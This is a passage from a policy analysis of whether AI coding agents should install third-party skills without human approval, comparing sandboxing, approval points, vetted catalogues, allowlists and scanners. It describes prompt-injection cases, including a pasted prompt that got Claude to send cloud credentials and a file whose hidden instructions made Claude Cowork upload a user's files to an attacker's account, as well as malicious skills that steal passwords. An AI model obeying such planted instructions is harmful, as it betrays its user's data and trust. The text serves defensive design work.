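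### Work that continues while nobody is watching

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Simon Willison (2025) describes turning off Claude Code's permission prompts and asking it to get a new text-recognition model running on unusual hardware. The task took 40 minutes and three further messages, and Willison had breakfast in the meantime. He says an agent that works this way feels like "a completely different product".

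An agent often discovers that it needs a skill partway through a long job, when nobody is there to approve one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting where an automated check replaces most permission prompts. The company complained that under the old default, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, now has agents that work on research problems overnight and have code ready for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

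These examples mostly concern prompts for commands, which can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. Agents install skills far less often, so requiring approval only for installations would interrupt developers less. An agent can also ask about only some actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a system that the Nuro engineer Kai Zhou built before auto mode was available, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Under such a system, people would still have to decide whether installing a stranger's skill is routine.

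Removing approval prompts may not make agents more dangerous. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. One likely reason is that people approve almost every prompt. But the two groups of users may have differed in other ways, and auto mode still checks each action.

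### Installing a skill compared with reading the web

Most public skills contain only a text file. An agent allowed to browse the web could find a tutorial with the same text and follow it, and hardly anyone wants to approve every page an agent reads. A rule that agents must ask before installing skills is also easy to sidestep. *@skills* describes a system in which installing a skill means adding one line to a file, and any agent that can read files, run commands and fetch web addresses can do it.

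This argument works well for a skill that an agent reads once and discards. But an installed skill lasts longer and has more authority than a web page.

A mistake in an installed skill can affect every later task that matches the skill's description, while one in a web page usually affects a single task. A web page normally leaves the model's context when the session ends, or earlier if the harness shortens a long conversation. Agent Skills, the project that publishes the common format, advises harness makers to protect skills from this shortening because they are "durable behavioral guidance". The harness also finds installed skills again at the start of each session. The project recommends scanning a shared folder, so a skill that one agent installs can become available to other agents on the same computer.

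The Model Spec (2025), OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, tells models to treat any instructions in a web page or other tool output as information by default, not as orders. But OpenAI's developer guide to skills gives a skill's instructions "the same priority as other user-provided instructions". A skill can also carry permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of the risks in skills, describes an optional field in the format that lists pre-approved tools. At least one major agent uses the tools on that list without asking for confirmation.

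Results in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* suggest that the authority behind an instruction matters a great deal. In a benchmark of attacks hidden in content that an agent reads, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 tries. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The attacks differed in other ways, so authority may not explain the whole gap, but Anthropic's explanation is that its defences check whether an action fits what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. A harmful skill would have a similar advantage wherever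 the harness presents its text as the user's.

Harness makers could reduce that advantage by telling the model to treat skills it found by itself as reference material and to delete them after the task. In many harnesses the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, so the text arrives the same way a web page does. With those instructions, installing a skill would be much like reading the web, though the agent might follow the skill less reliably.

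### Putting the limits on actions

Text does no damage until an agent acts on it, so many builders would rather restrict what agents can do. In *Don't trust AI agents*, Gavriel Cohen (2026) argues that people should treat agents as "untrusted and potentially malicious" and limit the damage they can do. Cohen's agent framework, NanoClaw, runs each agent in a container, an isolated environment where it can see only the folders the user has shared. Docker (2026), which makes container software, applied this reasoning to installation when it announced a partnership with NanoClaw. Docker said that contained agents no longer need constant approval and "can install tools, adapt their environment, and iterate independently".

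Limits on files, network access, credentials and spending are effective regardless of what a skill's author intended. If credentials never enter the agent's environment, a malicious skill can't steal them, even if every reviewer missed it. If the agent has a prepaid balance of $20, no skill can make it spend $500. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allows writing only in the project folder and blocks the network by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

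*Shell + Skills + Compaction* (Guo, 2026) sets out a similar policy for OpenAI's developers, which allows skills and commands but limits network access to the few sites a task needs. The model receives a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and separate software inserts the real key only in requests to approved sites.

These limits address the harm malicious skills are known to have done. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills on a major marketplace stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The skills could have stolen little through an agent that had no access to any of these.

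Network access is the hardest part to control. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Mario Zechner (2025) calls most coding agents' protections "security theater". Zechner also doubts network limits, because cutting off the network makes an agent mostly useless and attackers can work around lists of approved sites.

Anthropic learned of such a workaround in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. An attacker could put a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers, which Cowork had to be able to reach, were on the approved list. Anthropic has since blocked this attack by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

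Sandbox limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. An agent that keeps installing skills will keep needing access to new sites and programs. If a person has to allow each one, they are still answering approval prompts, but for sites and programs instead of skills.

A skill can make an agent better at harmful tasks that its permissions already allow. An agent that may read code and write reports needs no further permission to explain how to exploit a flaw in that code. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five models with and without harmless skills. When users made harmful requests, the skills raised the rate of unsafe actions by an average of 6.1 to 15.7 points, depending on the benchmark. Expert-curated skills raised it by 12.7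 points and improved performance on harmless tasks by 8.7 points.

That result also weakens the case for asking a person, because a person would have had no obvious reason to reject these skills. The danger came from combining a useful procedure with a harmful request, which might arrive months after the installation. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of systems that build up skills over time, recommends checking before each use whether a skill is appropriate for the current request. It also argues that systems which acquire skills automatically must audit them automatically.

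Some people who favour limits on agents' actions also want skills reviewed. NanoClaw's own skills add code to the agent, and Cohen wants users to read that code first. OpenAI tells developers to inspect every skill and advises against letting consumers attach skills from an open catalogue.

### Skills the agent could have written

Zechner argues that once an agent can write and run code, "it's pretty much game over" for attempts to restrict it. Zechner's coding agent, pi, therefore has no permission prompts. A ban on downloading a 50-line script achieves little if the agent can write the same 50 lines. In *Pi*, Armin Ronacher (2026) reports having pi build its own task manager, code-review command and browser-automation skill.

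However, Ronacher uses this ability to avoid downloading skills. The agent made all of Ronacher's skills, which were "not downloaded from anywhere". A script that the agent writes may contain mistakes, but it has no outside author who might want the user's passwords. If the agent can write a script as good as a third-party skill, it has less reason to risk installing the skill.

The argument gives more reason to think that a skill adds little capability than to think that it is safe. It is weakest for skills that contain knowledge the model lacks, which are also among the most useful. In early tests, discussed in a later section, skills that agents wrote themselves did not help on average, while curated ones did.

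### An overnight conversion

Suppose a researcher leaves work at 7 p.m. and asks an agent to convert 2,000 files from an old laboratory instrument into an open format by 9 a.m. At 7:30 the agent finds it doesn't recognise the format. A public registry has a skill, written by someone the researcher has never heard of, that includes notes on the file layout and a conversion script. The conversion will take four hours.

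If the agent can install the skill without asking, it finishes at 11:30 p.m. and the files are ready in the morning. If it must wait for approval, it gets an answer at 9 a.m. and finishes at 1 p.m. The agent is idle for 13 and a half hours, but the researcher loses only four, because nobody would have used the files overnight. The loss would be larger if the job needed several skills in turn and the agent discovered each need after the researcher had gone home.

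A malicious skill might try to send the researcher's passwords to a stranger. Running it in a sandbox that contains no passwords prevents the theft, whether or not the agent has to ask before installing it.

The skill might also be wrong. For example, its notes might describe a newer version of the instrument, and its script might make every measurement ten times too large. The converted files would still open normally, and limits on the agent's actions wouldn't prevent the error because the agent is allowed to write those files. The researcher would probably have approved the skill too, since its name, author and install count wouldn't reveal the error. If the laboratory has known measurements, the agent could find the error by comparing a few converted files with them, which doesn't require approval. Keeping the original files read-only would make the mistake reversible.

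The agent could save most of that time without installing the skill permanently. It could load the skill in a temporary environment, work on copies of the files, and name the skill in its morning report. It would install the skill for later use only if the researcher agreed. The researcher could also tell the agent at 7 p.m. whether it may use outside skills. The overnight case therefore supports letting an agent load a skill for one job within firm limits, but gives much less reason to let it keep the skill without asking.

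### Evidence that would weaken the case

If the skills agents find for themselves made them much better at dangerous tasks, that would be strong evidence against letting them install skills without asking. The study of harmless skills described above used prepared collections, so it doesn't show what an agent would gain by searching a public registry. A better test would give the same contained agent a set of hazardous tasks with and without access to a registry. If the registry made a large difference, limiting the agent's access to files and networks would leave much of the danger in place, especially when the harmful output is text that the agent can give to its user.

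The case would also be weaker if skills often caused harm despite limits on agents' actions. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites an automated scan of 31,132 skills that found signs of likely malicious intent in about one in twenty, and another study that confirmed 157 malicious skills by running them. Neither figure measures how often a bad skill would do harm inside a well-configured sandbox. Anthropic describes individual failures but gives no rate. Operators of contained agents could measure the rate by recording how often skills cause harm and whether the harm came through an action that the limits allowed. If allowed actions often led to harm, someone would have to judge skills before agents used them.

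## The case for human approval of each installation

People who want a person to approve each installation point out that an installed skill remains after the current task ends. *Agent Skills*, from the documentation for the JavaScript package manager pnpm, gives a similar reason for withholding skills until somebody approves them, because an agent follows a skill "in every session" and the skill may include scripts for the agent to run.

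Adding a skill changes the agent even though the model stays the same. Users who gave the agent access to their email and files agreed to that access for an agent without the skill. Similarly, a firm that gives a bookkeeper access to its accounts hasn't agreed to let the bookkeeper take instructions from a stranger, even sensible ones. The person who granted the access should therefore decide whether the agent may keep it with the new skill.

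Publishers and hosts also expect somebody to check skills. GitHub (2026) warns that it does not verify the skills its command-line program installs and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts. GitHub leaves that check to the user, so a skill that an agent installs without asking may not have been checked by anyone.

### An installed skill uses the access the agent already has

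Installing a skill adds no new permissions, so if the agent can't read a password, neither can the skill. But *Beyond Maliciousness*, the October 2026 study, explains that installation gives the skill authority to direct the agent "persistently and without per-action confirmation". An agent with access to a customer database might follow a skill's instruction to upload the records. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its own legitimate access on someone else's behalf.

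The researchers had language models read every file in 6,309 public skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub to measure how much of an agent's access the skills could use. They found evidence that half could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could use credentials. Seven in ten had at least one elevated capability of this kind.

Only 5.4% of the skills looked malicious or suspicious. Among the 1,621 whose capabilities created the most exposure, four in five showed no sign of bad intent, so a scan for malice would let them through. But a well-meant skill that reads an access token and contacts an outside server may still be unsuitable for some users, depending on what the token unlocks and whether they are allowed to send data to that server. The best reason to ask the user instead of relying on a scanner alone is that the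 user may know both facts, which the registry doesn't have.

These figures describe what the skills could lead an agent to do. The researchers ran nearly all of the skills once in a sandbox and recorded shell use for only about one in twelve, although a single run tests few of a skill's instructions. The company that makes the scanner conducted the study, which excluded the most popular skills and those nobody uses.

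The same data suggest that a harness needn't request approval for every skill with equal urgency. Nearly half of the skills scored zero for exposure. Only 397 could both read credentials and send data over the network, and the study recommends that marketplaces review such skills by hand.

### Where approval can sit

A harness could stop and ask a person at any of seven points.

| Point | What a person can know | What asking costs |
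|---|---|---|
| Search | What the agent wants to find, and where it will look | An interruption before there is a candidate to judge |
| Download | The skill's name, publisher and popularity | A prompt for each candidate, including those the agent later rejects |
| Installation | The full text and scripts of this version, but not its future tasks | A few minutes' reading per skill, and a delay if nobody is available |
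| First loading | The full text and the task at hand | An interruption mid-task, when the user wants a result |
| Running a script | The exact command | Frequent prompts, each showing one step of a longer procedure |
| Using a credential | Which account the agent will use, and for what | A delay mid-task, with no protection against harm that needs no credential |
| Updating | Exactly what has changed since the last approval | A prompt for every new version while the skill remains installed |

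Installation is a good time to ask for approval because the user can read the whole skill before the agent starts following it. Later, when the agent explains an action to the user, it may already be following the skill's instructions. Reading each skill is manageable if installations are rare. A SKILL.md of median length takes around four minutes to read, plus any time spent on scripts.

A skill's author can also remove some later approval prompts by listing pre-approved tools. According to Anthropic, this list can authorise shell commands in Claude Code that the harness runs before Claude has read the skill, unless the user's own rules block them or require approval. A person who checks the skill at installation can see the list before it takes effect.

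Approval at installation can't replace later checks. The person approving a skill doesn't yet know which tasks it will affect, and may miss a harmful line in a long file. A prompt before the agent makes a payment or uses a password would still be useful.

### How pnpm and Hermes Agent ask for approval

pnpm installs the packages that a JavaScript project depends on, and since version 12.11.0 those packages can supply skills to agents. After each install, pnpm lists the packages whose skills await approval. It doesn't link any of these skills into the agent's skill folders until somebody runs `pnpm approve`. A pending skill doesn't make the install fail, so an agent can get on with other work in the meantime. This partly answers the objection about overnight jobs, although a task that needs the skill still has to wait.

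One approval covers every skill in the package and in all its later versions. Suppose a team reads a package's only skill and approves the package. If the next release adds a second skill with a script, pnpm will link that skill without a new approval, and the original approval will still apply if someone else takes over the package. In effect, the team has decided to trust the package's publisher, much like the approach in the next section, where an organisation approves sources instead of single skills.

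pnpm records the decision in a settings file. An agent that can edit this file or run the approval command could probably approve a skill itself, so the gate depends on the harness reserving those actions for a person.

By default, the Hermes agent can save a procedure it has worked out as a skill without asking the user. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, a user can turn on a setting, `skills.write_approval`, that makes Hermes hold every new skill, edit and deletion for review. The user can see exactly which lines would change before approving or rejecting each change. This review matters for third-party text too, because the agent can turn a web page into a skill without installing anything from a registry. But the user can also approve all pending changes with one command, and might do so without reading them.

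Hermes scans all the files in skills from online registries before installation. Users can override its milder warnings but not a "dangerous" verdict. Hermes also records a fingerprint of the files and can later check whether the published version has changed.

Hermes leaves skills found inside a code repository inactive until the user trusts the repository, and scans them again whenever their content changes. Scheduled jobs follow the user's earlier decision and never grant trust themselves. The same rule would suit an agent working overnight.

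### Current defaults in the main coding agents

Gemini CLI asks users about skills more often than the other three coding agents compared here. According to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, users must confirm the source when they install a skill from a remote address, and the agent must ask again every time it activates one. A copy of the documentation on Mintlify adds that the activation prompt gives the skill's name, its purpose and the folder it will gain access to. However, Google's *Activate skill tool (activate_skill)* directs users who want the Gemini 4 Argon model to a different harness, Antigravity.

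Cursor's *Agent Skills* states that "Skills aren't imported on their own." To import skills from a GitHub repository, a user has to install a plugin that contains them. But Cursor also loads any skills it finds in certain folders, including those used by Claude and Codex, and its agent applies them automatically by default. A skill that somebody approved for Claude Code can therefore start directing Cursor's agent without anyone approving it for Cursor.

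Codex has a built-in installer that can also download skills from other repositories when the user asks. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex must by default get approval before a command uses the network or edits files outside the project. It also protects the project's `.agents` folder from changes. Installing a skill from the internet will usually trigger an approval request, but the request covers a connection or a file, not whether the skill should direct the agent from then on. Users can also have a second agent review eligible requests for them. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex detects newly installed skills automatically and can use them whenever a task matches their descriptions.

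Claude Code watches its main skill folders and picks up new or edited skills during a session. By default, Claude can use any of them. A skill's list of pre-approved tools takes effect even when Claude Code runs non-interactively in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic advises people to review these lists before running Claude Code in a repository, and lets organisations disable the lists for project and personal skills.

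### Governing an upgrade and governing an execution

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a new ability needs its own decision. The paper studies robots with installable software modules, and distinguishes deciding whether a robot may perform an action now from deciding whether a new version of a module may become part of the robot at all. An ordinary permission prompt is a decision of the first kind, while approving an installation or update is one of the second.

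For example, an agent with permission to read a user's address book and send emails might install a skill for running marketing campaigns. A check on execution would allow each email. Checking the upgrade would mean deciding whether rules written for occasional emails are still adequate for an agent that knows how to contact everyone in the address book.

Qin and colleagues propose four checks on each new version:

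- Interface: can the rest of the system still call the module correctly?
- Policy: do the existing rules still constrain it well enough?
- Behaviour: does it act in unexpected or unsafe ways?
- Recovery: if it fails, can the system stop it safely and return to the old version?

A version that passes the first checks runs in a sandbox, then alongside the current version without controlling the robot. If it is activated, monitoring continues and the system can restore the old version.

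In a test over six rounds of upgrades on a simulated robot arm, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks when the system installed every new version immediately, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. When the system checked each version first, the robot completed 67.4% of its tasks and there were no unsafe activations. Rollback worked in only 79.8% of the cases where a module's behaviour drifted after activation, so being able to undo an upgrade doesn't remove the need to check it first.

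The experiment supports a separate decision about upgrades, but it doesn't show that a person should make that decision, because the checks were largely automatic. The experiment also used prepared faults in a simulation. Skills are likely to be harder to check, since text that gives an agent general advice has no fixed set of movements to test.

### Monitoring the people who approve

A reviewer who approves everything adds delay without protection. A later section examines experiments on how people respond to approval prompts. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a system in which an agent turns its repeated work into scripted skills, automated checks filter the candidates, and a person decides whether to approve each one after seeing what would change. They call this reliance on the reviewer "a bet" that can be lost, and they propose a way to detect when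 a reviewer is approving everything.

The system would therefore record how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject a request and how often they open the supporting evidence. Approvals within seconds, unopened evidence and a quarter without rejections would be warning signs. If these persist, the system would stop admitting skills of that type unattended.

Time and evidence are useful measures because they don't require anyone to know whether a decision was correct. The rejection rate is harder to interpret when a reviewer handles few requests. If one skill in twenty deserves rejection, a careful reviewer who sees ten in a quarter has about a 60% chance of seeing none that do. For a reviewer who sees 60, the chance falls to about 5%.

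Reviewers could also open the evidence without reading it. An organisation could check for this by occasionally adding a skill with a known fault to the queue. Weber and Taneja's experiments measured the consistency and cost of agents but did not test whether monitoring improves reviewers' decisions. The proposal fits organisations better than individuals, who usually have nobody to act on the results.

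### What a useful request would show

A request that gives only a skill's name and popularity leaves a person with little basis for a decision. A better request for the file-conversion skill in the overnight example might look like this invented one:

| Item | What the request might show |
|---|---|
| Source | A GitHub account with no other published skills |
| Version | A fingerprint of these exact files, with a new request if they change |
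| Scripts | One Python script of 140 lines, which downloads one other package |
| Access needed | Reads the input folder, writes to the output folder, uses the network only during setup and needs no credentials |
| New ability | Converted five of five test files correctly, compared with none without the skill |

The harness can obtain a skill's source and version directly, but fixing the skill's version doesn't fix the versions of its dependencies. *Beyond Maliciousness* found that 99% of the skills that declared dependencies had at least one with no fixed version. The same version of a skill could download different code next month, so the approval request should list the dependencies too.

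The access a skill needs is harder to establish, because authors rarely describe it and often get it wrong when they do. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any pre-approved tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. The common format also has no dedicated field for declaring that a skill reads credentials.

The study suggests that a marketplace or independent assessor should examine a skill's files and write a profile of what the skill can do. In the study's example, a skill for uploading reports, the profile would state that a script reads a local report, takes an access token from the computer's settings and sends the report to an outside service. It would cite the evidence for each capability and advise the reviewer to check how sensitive the report is, what the token gives access to and where the report is sent. Nobody has yet tested whether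 such profiles lead to better decisions.

The hardest item to state is what new abilities the skill would give the agent. That depends on the agent's model, other skills and permissions. For example, a skill that explains a file format adds nothing if the model can already work with that format. Measuring access can miss a new ability entirely, because a page of expert advice may let the agent do something new without any access beyond what it already uses.

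A harness could measure part of the difference a skill makes before asking a person to approve it. Anthropic recommends trying a few realistic prompts in fresh sessions, with the skill turned on and then off, and offers a command that automates this comparison for skills in plugins. The results would show whether the skill helps with its advertised job, but would be much less informative about harmful requests or unusual combinations of skills, because nobody thought to include them in the test.

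## The case for approving sources instead of single skills

A team that approves a package in pnpm is trusting its publisher, and some companies trust whole catalogues in the same way. A specialist reviews a collection of skills once, and agents can then install anything in it without asking. An organisation can also keep an allowlist of sources its agents may install from, and the harness blocks all others. find-skills' preference for well-known publishers is an informal version of the same idea.

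### One review for many users

Judging a skill can take expertise and equipment that most users don't have. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe a skill called math-calculator, which has a harmless description but contains a script that gives an attacker control of the user's computer. To find such skills, they ran 4,287 suspicious ones in isolated containers that held fake access keys, and recorded what each one did. Two researchers with security expertise then reviewed the 762 that showed a warning sign. They confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 (0.16%). *MalSkills* (2026) later reported 400 among about 150,000 (0.27%).

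A user can run an automated scanner instead, but its warnings are hard to interpret. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) tested six scanners on 1,147 skills. The best one overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Because malicious skills are rare, most of its warnings in a real registry would be false alarms. If 160 skills in 100,000 were malicious, it would catch about 149 of them and flag about 6,300 harmless ones, so about one warning in 43 would be right. This estimate is rough because the test skills were not a random sample of any registry.

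A catalogue's operator can handle false alarms better than a user can, because it can have a specialist check each flagged skill or choose a similar skill instead. One review also serves many users. If 10,000 people each spent four minutes reading the same skill, they would spend about 670 hours in total. An expert could spend two full working days on the skill, which is less than 3% of that time.

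Checking publishers can also stop many bad skills at once. A single actor who impersonated well-known brands was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. A catalogue that verified publishers' identities could have rejected all of that actor's skills.

Approving sources lets the agent keep working alone. In the overnight example, the agent would not have had to wait for the researcher if a vetted catalogue had contained the file-conversion skill.

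### Catalogues in use

Chainguard, a company that maintains secure versions of open-source software, launched a catalogue of reviewed skills in March 2026. Anyone with an account can install skills from its public registry, but only Chainguard can add them. The company takes popular skills from community registries and checks them against its rules. According to Chainguard, the rules target unrestricted shell access, overly broad tool permissions, and vague descriptions that could lead an agent to use a skill at the wrong time. An automated agent fixes the problems one at a time and records each change.

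Every skill comes with a report that lists what Chainguard changed and the exact version of the original it started from. In Chainguard's example, a skill adds educational comments to code. The original instructions implied that the agent could run the code, but the agent only needed to read and annotate it, so the published version drops that permission.

This process is more like an automated editor applying experts' rules than an expert reading every line. The example report lists files that are not Markdown text as "copied verbatim". Here the only such file was a licence, but in other skills it could be a script. Chainguard may check scripts without editing them, but at launch it listed checks for encoded payloads, credentials and network access among the rules it planned to add. Without those checks, a skill like math-calculator might pass.

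Agents can also search the catalogue through an MCP server and load any skill they choose from it, with no separate installation step. According to Chainguard, if a search finds nothing suitable, the server instructs the agent to ask the user before looking on the open internet. The model may not follow that instruction, so an administrator who wanted to enforce it would also need to block other sources.

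Replit, a platform where people build software with an AI agent, audits the skills in its own picker for safety, but tells users to review skills from external sources themselves. Its documentation also directs users to skills.sh for community skills, so they can easily leave the audited set.

A badge may also cover less than users assume. OpenAI reviews plugins that carry its "OpenAI Verified" badge for quality, reliability and usefulness, but warns that the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy and security review.

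### Allowlists that administrators control

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting called `strictKnownMarketplaces` in public preview. When an enterprise uses it, GitHub Copilot installs plugins only from marketplaces the enterprise has listed. It applies in Copilot's command-line version and the VS Code editor.

Claude Code has a setting with the same name. With no list, it allows every marketplace, and with an empty list it allows none, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. Claude Code checks the list again at each update, so developers can't keep using a forbidden marketplace they added before the rule existed. They also can't override the list with their own settings.

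An administrator can still leave gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes most of its policy from one place by default, so a marketplace list in a file on developers' computers may have no effect if the company sets any policy in its online console. The list also governs plugins, not the skill folders that find-skills copies directly to a user's computer. To prevent that copying, an administrator would probably have to block the installer command or restrict network access. Claude Code's managed settings support both.

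In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, new plugins are generally off until an administrator enables them. The administrator can let members install a plugin, install it for everyone, or disable it, and can set this separately for each role. However, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes an exception for plugins that contain only skills. Once an administrator enables such a plugin for the workspace, other eligible members can use it even if their role shows it as disabled.

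Codex applies a stricter rule to MCP servers. If an administrator sets an allowlist, Codex enables a server only when both its name and its identity match an approved entry, so a different server can't be enabled just by using an approved name.

An allowlist enforces a decision to trust a source, but it doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the skills there. A company could approve its own marketplace of ten carefully checked skills, or a public one with thousands that nobody has read.

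### What SkillTester measures

In *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) present SkillTester, a public tool that scores a skill's usefulness and security separately. They compare the behavior described in SKILL.md with what the skill's files do, and write tasks based on both. An agent then attempts each task once with the skill and once without it, using the same model and environment.

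The usefulness score is the average over all tasks, each scored as follows:

- 0 if the agent doesn't use the skill, or fails with it
- 100 if the agent succeeds with the skill and fails without it
- 20 to 100 if the agent succeeds both ways, depending on cost

SkillTester scores a skill's token and time use by calculating 50 − 25 × log₂(amount used with the skill / amount used without it) for each, then averaging the two. A skill that halves both scores 75, while one that doubles both gets 25, raised to 35 by a further adjustment because the agent still succeeded. Comparing the two attempts avoids crediting a skill for what the model could already do, although luck can affect the result when the agent tries each task only once.

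SkillTester tests separately whether a skill leads to unsafe actions, exceeds its intended access or mishandles sensitive data, then averages the three pass rates into a security score. It labels a score of 100 "Pass", a score from 80 to just under 100 "Caution" and anything lower "Risky".

The average can hide a serious weakness. A skill that passes every test in the first two groups but fails 60% of the sensitive-data tests scores 80 and gets "Caution". A catalogue that admits skills automatically should therefore set a minimum score for each group. Even a "Pass" covers only the tests that someone wrote, and Wang and colleagues do not present it as exhaustive certification.

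Automated review is also weaker in specialist fields. *Dynamic Agent Skills* cites an audit of 75 medical research skills that found 57.3% fell below the threshold for even a limited release. The automated audit agreed only moderately with experts, with a correlation of 0.449, where 1 means perfect agreement.

### Controls beyond the initial review

The same survey lists eight controls that a deployment would need but does not assign them to anyone. The last column below is this report's suggestion of who is best placed to operate each.

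| Control | What it covers | Best placed to operate it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan before admission | Code, instructions, sandbox tests and the repository's background | Catalogue |
| Search monitoring | Descriptions written to manipulate which skills agents find and choose | Catalogue |
| Package manifest | Dependencies, permissions, network addresses, tools and bundled models | Catalogue |
| Check before use | Whether the skill suits the current request | Harness |
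| Containment | Files, network access, program output and bundled models | Harness |
| Change log | Every addition, edit, merger, split and removal | Catalogue, plus the harness if the agent edits skills |
| Release gate | Usage policies and standards for particular fields | Catalogue or organisation |
| Market governance | Ownership, takedowns, repairs, abandoned repositories and disclosure to users | Catalogue |

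A catalogue can apply most of these controls, but only the harness has access to the current request and can limit what the agent does in response. Agents that install freely from a vetted catalogue therefore still need the harness to limit their actions.

### Updates, coverage and blind spots

One objection is that review lags behind updates. Chainguard keeps each skill at the version it reviewed, and reviews the skill again when the original changes or when Chainguard adds a rule. Users wait longer for fixes, but the delay also gives someone a chance to catch a malicious update before it reaches them. The delay is most harmful when an update fixes a security flaw.

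An allowlist alone doesn't provide this protection, because it checks where an update comes from but not what has changed. Automatic updates are a standard feature of plugin marketplaces, according to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*.

Catalogues also cover only a small share of existing skills. By June, Chainguard had over 1,000 reviewed community skills, roughly one for every 1,900 distinct skill files on GitHub in July. This ratio understates the value of catalogues, because Chainguard chooses popular skills and many public skills have few users. But an agent has the most reason to search on its own when it needs something unusual. The overnight conversion skill, from an unknown author, would probably not be in the catalogue, so the agent would have to wait until morning. Chainguard also offers private registries, so organisations can reduce this problem by adding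 the skills they expect to need.

Reviewers can also miss problems they aren't looking for. NVIDIA scans its Verified Skills for vulnerabilities and malicious intent before signing them. *SkillPrivus* (2026) checked 37 of them for data handling that didn't fit their stated purpose or ordinary expectations of privacy, and flagged 24 (65%). The verified skills did no better than the paper's whole collection, in which 307 of 563 (55%) were flagged. These automated flags mark possible violations, not confirmed harm.

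Reviewing skills separately can also miss risks that arise when an agent combines them. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) explains that an agent can use the capabilities of all its installed skills in the same session. One skill might have a good reason to read passwords and another to send files to a server, but together they could leak the passwords. A catalogue of 1,000 skills has 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to review by hand, but a harness could check combinations of the few skills that an agent has installed.

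A reviewer's mistake can affect every user of the catalogue, so the operator's legal responsibility matters more (discussed later). Open registries already make such mistakes. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that scan submissions. A pull-only catalogue should do better because it can be selective, but the studies described here did not compare it with open registries.

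### Screening for malice and screening for capability

Reviewers mostly look for skills that would harm the user or work badly, so a skill that is safe for its user and works very well will pass, even in a sensitive field. Suppose a skill gives accurate advice on troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses. It has no scripts, needs no passwords and sends nothing over the network. Chainguard's checks on shell access, permissions and vague descriptions would give no reason to reject it, although it could help someone trying to make a weapon as well as a vaccine laboratory.

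Scanners do flag some powerful skills, but usually because those skills resemble malware. When *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skills for suspicious content, the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools, such as skills for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its flaws). A reviewer looking for malice would be right to approve them. Yang and colleagues also found that many false alarms came from sensitive operations that served a skill's legitimate purpose. Better detection of malice won't solve this problem, because improved scanners should raise fewer warnings about such skills.

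Skills that enable harm without being malicious may be much more common than malicious ones. *Dynamic Agent Skills* cites a count of 4,858 harmful skills among 98,440, a share about 30 times the one that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The comparison is rough because a language model produced the larger count by scoring skills against usage policies. The survey recommends a release gate for such skills but describes its governance as immature.

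SkillTester's method could supply part of that gate. It measures how much ability a skill adds by comparing attempts with and without it. A score of 100 on ordinary tasks is a reason to recommend the skill, but the same score on hazardous tasks would be a reason to withhold it or restrict who can install it. An operator could reduce the amount of testing by covering only skills in sensitive fields.

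But the result would apply only to the model and harness tested. A stronger model might succeed with instructions that a weaker one couldn't follow, or might not need the skill at all. The operator would therefore have to repeat the tests as new models appeared, and would need hazardous tasks that most software companies lack the expertise to write.

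## What phone app and browser extension prompts show about human approval

Asking a person to approve each skill protects them only if they read the request, understand it and sometimes refuse. Since at least 2006, researchers have studied how people respond to similar requests on phones and in browsers, and one maker of coding agents has recently published its own figures.

### Android's installation list

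Early versions of Android asked for approval at installation, as some harnesses now do for skills. After pressing "Download", the user saw a list of what the app could use, such as the camera or text messages, and had to accept the whole list or cancel. Android 2.2 had 134 of these permissions.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and then interviewed 25 people in person to find out whether people used the permissions list. The interviewers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't mention security. They asked each person to install a coupon app and, after the permissions page, asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people who had installed apps by themselves before, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 hadn't looked but knew about them, and 10 didn't know the list existed. Similarly, 17.5% of people in the survey said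 they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

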